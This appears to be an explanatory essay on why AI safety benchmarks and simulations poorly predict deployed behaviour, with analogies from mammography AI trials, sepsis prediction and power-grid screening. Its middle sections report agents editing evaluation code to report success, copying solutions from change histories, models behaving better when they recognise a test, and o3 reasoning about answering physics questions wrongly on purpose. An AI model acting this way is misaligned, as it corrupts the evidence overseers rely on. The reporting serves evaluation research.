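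Outsiders usually have no access to such conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three of the production rates on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But for six categories related to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is finished, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations involving such work.

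Agents are also harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems, and a developer can't safely run an untested model on live ones. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to generate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent. A third model, used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services. Misbehaviour rates were also similar in simulated and real sessions when the same model produced both.

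### The software around the model

Many products run a model inside a program, known as a scaffold, that gives it tools, reviews its answers or splits up its work. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how three such programs change benchmark scores. He tested six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions), and the ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Pooling 60,112 scored answers gave these results:

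| Arrangement | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.9% |
| Loop of reasoning and simple tools (ReAct) | 75.1% |
| Second copy of the model as critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers. The drop of 7.3 percentage points amounts to one extra failure for every 14 cases.

Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This small share is consistent with one extra failure in 14, because each answer is either safe or unsafe and most of the variance therefore lies between individual answers. With an average safe rate of 74%, the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the four rates in the table is less than 0.001, about half a percent of the total. A company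 that switched to map-reduce would still see failures rise from 24.1% of cases to 31.4%, an increase of 30%.

The figure of one in 14 also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on common misconceptions and about 8 on social bias, left the sycophancy score almost unchanged, and raised the refusal score by 8.4 points. If the four benchmarks had equal weight, the average loss would be about 4.7 points, or one extra failure in 21 cases. The refusal score rose even though Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the harmful requests under map-reduce, compared with 94.4% on its own, because the benchmark also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

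Averages over models are no safer to rely on. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8 points. The average over five models was a gain of 0.4 points, which would mislead a company using Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4.

Part of the overall loss arose because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. Gringras tracked 150 map-reduce runs and found option labels in 75 of the original questions, but in no more than five of the prompts for any one subtask. When he put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. In a small test with 50 questions about social bias, a ready-made map-reduce program that included the whole question at every step lost 4 points, compared with 28 for his version. The result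 therefore applies to one implementation, but in a real product the same step could drop a user's instruction or a warning.

Question format affects safety scores even without a scaffold. When Gringras asked for free-text answers instead of multiple choice, scores changed by about 5 to 20 points, although he also had to change the scoring method. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57% to 42%) but worse in free text (60% to 75%). A buyer comparing the two models on the same questions would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the format.

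### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks for agents rank models in a similar order, as a buyer who relies on one benchmark may assume. They used three benchmarks and 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. In AgentHarm, testers ask the model to carry out harmful tasks. In InjecAgent, they plant instructions in the text the model reads. In R-Judge, the model labels records of other agents' work as safe or unsafe.

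The three benchmarks ranked the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm but the second-worst on InjecAgent, and it labelled only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task. Each benchmark measures a different behaviour, so the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a good score on one is poor evidence about the others.

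Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from their first seven models. Among those, models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The strongest association in the study was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a developer can reasonably expect a result on one to carry over partly to the other. The correlation between InjecAgent and the jailbreak test was only 0.21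 and was not statistically significant.

A scoring rule can also reward a model that labels every case the same way. R-Judge's main measure is the F1 score, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has 100% recall and 52.7% precision, for an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

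*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of agreement between four benchmarks' rankings of 12 newer models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10, whereas four random rankings would average 0.25. However, ten of the 12 models had a failure rate of zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them.

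Their AgentDojo result deserves particular caution. Planted instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, but never on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable models following all instructions, including planted ones, and note that the rankings were consistent across most of AgentDojo's settings. But a scoring error would also be consistent across settings, and it would more easily explain the contrast with InjecAgent.

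In 34 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that often has invented tools. Four run real software in containers, and only one uses live systems. In 24, the testers measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refuses every task could get a perfect score. The review also notes that nobody has validated benchmark results against data on real incidents. Without such a check, a developer cannot tell whether halving the failure rate on a benchmark would halve the number of incidents, or change it at all. OpenAI's comparison with production rates comes close to such a check for chatbots, but it counts graded misbehaviour rather than harm.

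### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A benchmark score can become meaningless if the test cases end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised safe responses to all 1,000 prompts in a published benchmark but fails on 5% of new prompts of the same kind. It will pass every test, and the 3/n rule will give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. That bound does not apply to new prompts, because the memorised ones are not exchangeable with them.

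Agents can also find answers during the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases from step-by-step records of what agents did. Some agents found the solutions to cybersecurity exercises in blog posts. Others, asked to fix a program, found the fix in later versions stored in its change history. Some also altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

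Faulty grading can also make benchmark scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%, and overly strict tolerances that understated Claude Opus 4.5's result on another by 17%. In a benchmark where agents serve airline customers, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could do reliably.

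Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can repair real software. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Together, these faults make high scores especially hard to interpret. If, for 30% of the problems, the tests reject every correct solution a programmer would naturally write, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 70%. A model that scored 80% would probably have memorised some of the expected solutions. Solutions that pass may also be of poor quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

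These errors matter for safety even though SWE-bench measures ability. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do a certain kind of damage. A faulty test that gives the model too low a score would then make the product look safer than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

Even without contamination, a model may recognise that a case it has never seen is a test and behave differently because of it. The test cases and the deployment cases are then not exchangeable, even if they cover the same subjects in the same proportions.

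Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

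These figures show what the model can do when asked. A second measurement used its written reasoning to track how often it thinks about tests while working. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, all measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in production.

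OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The effect on a failure rate could be large. Suppose a model always behaves well when it believes it is being tested and misbehaves in 1% of all other cases. If it recognises 99% of test cases, its measured failure rate is 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in deployment is 0.95%, or 95 times the measured rate. Reweighting the test cases by type of request would not correct this, because the model responds differently to the same type of request depending on whether it believes it is being tested.

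The distortion can also make a model look less capable. Kirgis and colleagues cite a record in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would count against it. In another record, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. A tester who looked only at the final answer would have missed this reasoning.

### Comparison, regression testing and refutation

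Benchmark developers do not necessarily intend their benchmarks as certificates. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The developers said the benchmarks were meant to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account. Those working in industry evaluated their own deployed systems with red teams, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and he gives each dataset an estimated expiry date because models soon absorb published prompts. Another had planned to maintain his but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. The sample was small and recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, so it cannot show how common these practices are.

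Comparing two models requires weaker assumptions than certifying one, because some errors cancel, such as a judge being equally harsh on both. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a comparison tool for buyers such as a Norwegian public agency that has no suitable benchmark in its own language. One model plays the user, the candidate responds, and a third model judges the conversation. They tested the tool by comparing ordinary models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With the more reliable judges, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. But a single run of an ordinary model typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, so a buyer who runs the test once could easily pick the wrong model.

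Gautam and colleagues state that the scores can be used for comparisons under a fixed set of scenarios, models and settings, and explicitly say that they cannot be used to certify a deployment. Replacing the model that plays the user can change the difference between two candidates' scores as well as the scores themselves. When the researchers compared two real candidates for public-sector use, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

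Developers can rerun a fixed test after every update, a practice software engineers call regression testing. If failures rise from 2 to 40 in 1,000 cases, something has probably gone wrong, whether or not the cases resemble real traffic. A fall from 40 to 2 is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the new version on prompts similar to those in the test.

Benchmarks are also better at refuting a claim of safety than at supporting one. No term in the formula for R can be negative, so a single term gives a lower bound:

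R ≥ w₁ · r₁.

If a benchmark represents 5% of traffic and the model fails on 10% of it, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, whatever happens in the other 95%. A developer who claimed a rate below 0.1% would be wrong. The tester must still check that the failures are real and would occur in the product, since faulty grading or a lost answer option can produce false failures. But models usually look safer when the test is contaminated or they recognise it, so failures that occur despite these effects are strong evidence.

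Deliberately chosen tests may be the only practical way to test for rare and severe failures. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better than simulated deployment for such failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A tester who suspects the weakness can write prompts that provoke it directly, but the results won't show how often users will provoke it.

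## Cancer detection rates and patient outcomes in breast screening

After testing a model on benchmarks or in simulations, a developer still has to predict what will happen when people use it. Researchers can measure this instead with a randomised trial, by randomly assigning people to be treated with or without the AI system and comparing the two groups' outcomes. The comparison includes the effects of the AI's errors and of its users' reactions, so nobody has to estimate them separately.

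Radiologists in Sweden ran the first such trial of AI in breast screening, called MASAI, with about 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it, and 12% fewer women developed a cancer between screenings, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure how many women died of breast cancer, so a health service still has to infer the effect on deaths.

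### How the radiologists used the AI

The Swedish programme invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each examination. In the trial, a computer assigned examinations to one of two groups after staff had taken the images. The radiologists knew which group each examination was in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not.

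The comparison group had the usual two readings without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images once unaided and then again with the program's marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

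Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, 92% of examinations scored between 1 and 9 and so needed only one reading. The 7% that scored 10 included 208 of the 244 cancers the radiologists found.

The results for all the women come from Gommers and colleagues and from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*:

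| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity, called recall in classifier testing, is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Screening with AI found 338 of 420. False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 1.5% of women, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

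The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Some grew quickly after the screening, and others were already there but the radiologists missed them. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

### What a non-inferiority result allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning its main aim was to show that reading mammograms with AI is not much worse than reading them without it. The researchers set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers in the AI group than in the other group. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

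It passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above 1.20.

The margin is a value judgement, like the acceptable failure probability in Levy and Perl's proposal. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. For every 100,000 women, the AI method saves about 92,000 readings, roughly a year's work for one radiologist at 50 readings an hour. The best estimate is that it also prevents 21 interval cancers, but the number could instead rise by up to 32. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably accept that trade-off, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

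The health service could not claim that AI has been shown to reduce interval cancers. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) nevertheless refers to "significant decreases". A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

Non-inferiority margins also compound across updates. If a hospital adopted three updates in a row, and each could lead to 20% more interval cancers than the one before, the third could lead to 73% more than the original method.

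### 76 more cancers found, 11 fewer interval cancers

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it. If all 76 would otherwise have become interval cancers, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the group without AI, although random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal in both. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

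There are two likely explanations for the other 65 cancers. Some women in the comparison group probably had similar tumours that were still undetected when follow-up ended and that a later screening would find. In that case, AI led to an earlier diagnosis, which may or may not have improved the woman's chances. Other tumours may grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the woman because she has treatment she did not need.

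Overdiagnosis also raises the measured sensitivity. If all 65 additional cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 77%, closer to the 73.8% without AI.

The types of cancer suggest that many of the additional detections were useful. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread and are more likely to be harmless. But 12 of those were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is the greatest concern. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a statement by an expert panel, concludes that the additional cancers indicate a real benefit.

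Nobody can tell from a single tumour whether it would have caused harm, and estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. At the low end, AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate of 3.7% of cancers found at screening. At the high end, AuntMinnieEurope's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* reports a Danish estimate of a third. Applied to the 76 additional cancers, these rates give between 3 and 25 overdiagnosed women, but the rate among additional cancers could be higher than among all cancers found at screening. The next round of screening should help clarify this, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women if AI mostly brings diagnoses forward.

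Earlier technologies also increased detection without a clear benefit. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which older detection software increased the detection of in situ cancers by 34% without a matching rise in invasive ones. The software also caused more false alarms, and its use in screening could not be justified. Digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

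### How radiologists respond to a risk score

The trial's best estimate is a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and its confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 35%. Before the trial, researchers had run the same version of Transpara on old mammograms, and it gave its highest score to 45% of the examinations that came before an interval cancer. From that earlier result, a hospital might have concluded that AI could prevent nearly half of its interval cancers.

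Part of the difference may come from the radiologists, because a high score helps only if one of them calls the woman back. The researchers told them to call back women whose scores were in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms. Of the first 40,000 examinations with AI, 490 had scores this high. The radiologists called back 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not call back the other 301. Some of the 301 may have had cancers that the radiologists could not see, but calling them all back would also have caused many more false alarms.

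The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and expected low scores to reduce callbacks of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. This influence also carries a risk. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, so someone who reads these all day has little reason to stay alert. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe. Like the agents in Ray's experiments, which reacted to being blocked, the radiologists are part of the system, and the trial measured how they behaved in 2021 and 2022.

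The trial also covered only one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one version of the AI and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) found that a newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. The share of interval cancers given the highest score was almost the same for both versions, at 44.5% and 45.0%. These results give a buyer no reason to expect fewer interval cancers from the upgrade, despite the improvement for cancers found at screening.

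Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can reanalyze them with updated software. The new analysis would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would react to them.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. This makes trials shorter and smaller, but a treatment can improve the surrogate without helping the patient.

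Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for when a surrogate is good enough. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires that once researchers know a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the risk. At a single point in time,

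P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

In the terms used for AI guarantees, the effect on the surrogate is the certified quantity, the effect on the outcome is the target quantity, and this equation is the transfer assumption. It means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. If it holds, researchers can calculate the outcome under a treatment from how common each value of the surrogate is:

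P(outcome | treatment) = Σ P(outcome | surrogate = s) · P(surrogate = s | treatment).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of heart patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 3% of those without them. A drug reduces the share of patients with irregular heartbeats from 100% to 20%. The formula predicts that the death rate will fall from 6% to 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.6%. If the drug also damages the heart in some other way, the prediction is wrong, however well irregular heartbeats predict death in untreated patients.

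The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, a known risk factor for sudden death after a heart attack. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure, suppression of irregular heartbeats.

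The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Measuring irregular heartbeats in more patients would have given a more precise estimate of the drugs' effect on that surrogate, but it would not have revealed the higher death rate.

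Training a language model against a cost model can violate the criterion in the same way, for instance if the language model learns to lower its harm score by opening dangerous advice with a warning. The score may have predicted harm well for the language model's responses before this training, just as irregular heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's criterion is hard to check. Checking it requires data on the true outcome, and researchers use a surrogate to avoid collecting that data. They can apply the result to a similar treatment later only if they assume that the new treatment works in the same way. CAST does not show that irregular heartbeats would be a bad surrogate for every drug.

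### Interval cancers and deaths

In breast screening, the number of interval cancers is a credible surrogate for deaths and other harm. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis. It also cites randomised trials in which early detection through mammography reduced deaths from breast cancer.

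Prentice's criterion is more plausible here than it was for the heart drugs, because software that reads an image, unlike a drug, can affect a woman's health only by changing whether and when doctors find and treat a cancer. A full record of every diagnosis, with its date, the type and size of the tumour, and the treatment, might therefore come close to meeting the criterion.

The number of interval cancers is probably not enough on its own to judge how AI affects patients, because AI can help or harm women without changing that number. If AI finds a tumour that would otherwise have been found at the next screening two years later, the woman may live longer, but she would not have had an interval cancer either way. If AI finds a harmless tumour and she has surgery for it, she is worse off, but the number is still unchanged.

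In the AI group, 38 interval cancers were larger than two centimetres or had otherwise reached a later stage, compared with 48 in the other group, and 43 were of more aggressive types, compared with 59. These differences suggest that the effect on deaths could be better than the 12% reduction implies. However, the trial reported them only descriptively, and even the larger difference would arise by chance about one time in nine.

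Measuring deaths directly would take many more women and more years of follow-up. By then the AI and the mammography machines would have changed, so the result might apply to a system no longer in use. A health service that waits also goes without the time the AI saves radiologists. Interval cancers are a reasonable compromise, and a much closer stand-in for deaths than the program's accuracy on old images. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain for *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial provides stronger evidence than earlier technical studies but did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

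### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical records software, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it without a trial like MASAI. They had Epic's reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

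In 2021, University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model in their own hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why this was lower than Epic's figure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded warnings that came after a doctor had acted. Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any tests or treatment, because its predictions had relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

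Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
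|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site, and it lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But a threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. The last column matters too, because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count, when Epic advises against using the scores. If the model gives no useful warning for these patients, it catches only 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

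Sepsis is also hard to define. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently in nine hospitals and measured an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, which is common in research, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first test for lactate, a substance that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis. Both studies used this definition, which counts patients as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whose sepsis the doctors never recognise, the study therefore counts a false alarm, even though such patients could benefit most from a warning.

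According to Epic's figures for August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a 2026 analysis of 22 studies of Epic's models, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models.

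*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of whether patients do better when staff see the warnings, which none of these figures shows. The trial included 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in 2019, when only the first version existed. In one group, a flag appeared in the patient's record and a pharmacist received a message. In the other, staff saw no warnings. The typical patient in the first group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the second, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Antibiotic use did not increase.

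A model that ranks patients poorly can still help them if the warning reaches someone who can act on it and false alarms do little harm. Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that other studies had tested the score in isolation, which is not how hospitals would use it. His trial was small and took place in one emergency department. It cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist, so a hospital that shows the flag only to doctors cannot count on the same benefit. Wong and colleagues did not measure the new version's effect on deaths, and they call for research on it.

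## Power-grid screening under changed operating conditions

Grid operators use fast screening methods to pick out the equipment failures that could overload a power line, and they can check any single result by simulation in a fraction of a second. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses such simulations to show how a certificate for one of these methods fails when operating conditions change. Manoharan also tests a replacement that draws a new random sample for every decision.

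### Simulating the loss of each line

When a power line fails, other lines immediately take over its load. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two parallel lines that each carry 70% of their limit. If one fails, an operator can estimate that the other would carry about 140% of its limit, and a full simulation gives 134.8%. Protective equipment would then disconnect the second line, and the failures could spread into a blackout.

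A grid is "N−1 secure" if it can withstand the loss of any one major component. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, requires operators to assess their grids at least every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities do so every five minutes, and that one assessment for a region as large as the western United States may simulate over 9,000 failures.

An automatic controller may need to compare many grid settings in quick succession, and running a full set of simulations for each would take too long. A linear formula can quickly estimate how the load of a lost line would spread over the others, so a program can skip simulations that look unnecessary. Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, point out that such formulas cannot accurately represent voltages or losses, and they train a neural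 network instead. In 2024, however, Anderson and colleagues found few if any machine-learning tools in control rooms, because the grid's layout changes too often for the training data to stay valid. Manoharan also used the linear formula, but a neural network could replace it without changing the certificate's mathematics.

### A skip threshold set on past cases

The formula gives each possible outage a danger score equal to the worst overload it predicts on any line. To set a threshold, the developer fully simulates a collection of past outages and records which ones overload a line. These are called violations. The developer then picks the highest threshold at which at most 15% of the skipped outages are violations. This is a form of split conformal calibration, so it is valid if past and present outages are exchangeable.

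Manoharan tested the threshold on three public network models with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes. He stressed the networks by raising demand and letting generation follow only partly, which congested the lines. The threshold held on the 300-node network. On the other two, 50% to 86% of the skipped outages were violations.

These are extreme conditions. Across the cases Manoharan used, 63% of all outages on the 118-node network and 34% on the largest network would have overloaded a line, and no operator would knowingly run a grid in that state. The experiment shows how a threshold can fail, but not how often this would happen in practice.

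Adjusting the threshold as results came in helped only a little. On the largest network under stress, 97% of the outages that overloaded a line had a score that predicted no overload. No threshold on the score can separate these outages from the safe ones, and the violation rate stayed at about 50% or higher.

### Why past cases were misleading

The same score corresponded to a higher risk after operating conditions changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of past outages with a predicted overload of zero were violations. The grid was lightly loaded then, so the formula's errors rarely mattered. When the lines run close to their limits, an error of the same size can make the formula miss an overload, and the share of violations among outages with the same score rises to 50%.

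Reweighting past cases by their density ratio, as a developer can do with benchmark questions, may not help. If a score of zero is as common now as before, its density ratio is 1 and the reweighted estimate is still 5%. Weighting by the complete state of the grid would work in principle, because the same state and outage always give the same simulation result. But nobody knows how a new controller changes the probability of each state, and a state that never occurred before has no past cases to reweight.

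A controller can cause this change by itself. In a second experiment on the 300-node network, Manoharan kept demand the same but replaced the historical way of sharing out generation with a controller that minimises cost. The controller kept within the line limits while every line was working but did not account for what would happen if one failed. The share of outages that were violations rose from 30% to 61%. The old threshold now let through 16.6%, slightly over the limit, though it had held on this network before. Data from before the change could not have shown its effect, as with Ray's agents, which behaved differently once a gate blocked them.

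### An audit sample for every decision

Manoharan's replacement method uses the score only to decide which outages to simulate. Its guarantee comes from an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random from current conditions and checked in full. The method follows five steps for each setting the controller proposes.

1. Compute the danger score of every possible outage.
2. Draw a random sample of outages, without regard to which ones are dangerous, and simulate them fully.
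3. Start with the strictest threshold, which skips only the outages with the lowest scores. From the audited outages below it, compute a 90% upper bound on the violation rate of all outages below it.
4. If the bound is at most 15%, try the next, looser threshold. Stop at the first one that fails and keep the last one that passed.
5. Simulate every outage above that threshold and skip the unaudited ones below it.

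If the audit finds no violations, 15 audited outages below the threshold are enough, because 0.85^15 is just under 10%. The fixed order in step 4 matters because the program would have many chances to pass a bad threshold by luck if it could try them all and keep the loosest one that passed.

The theorem guarantees that, with at least 90% probability, no more than 15% of the outages below the chosen threshold are violations. It assumes nothing about past data, the controller or the accuracy of the score, because the audit sample comes from the same set of outages that the bound describes. If the score is useless, the program simulates every outage, which is slow but safe.

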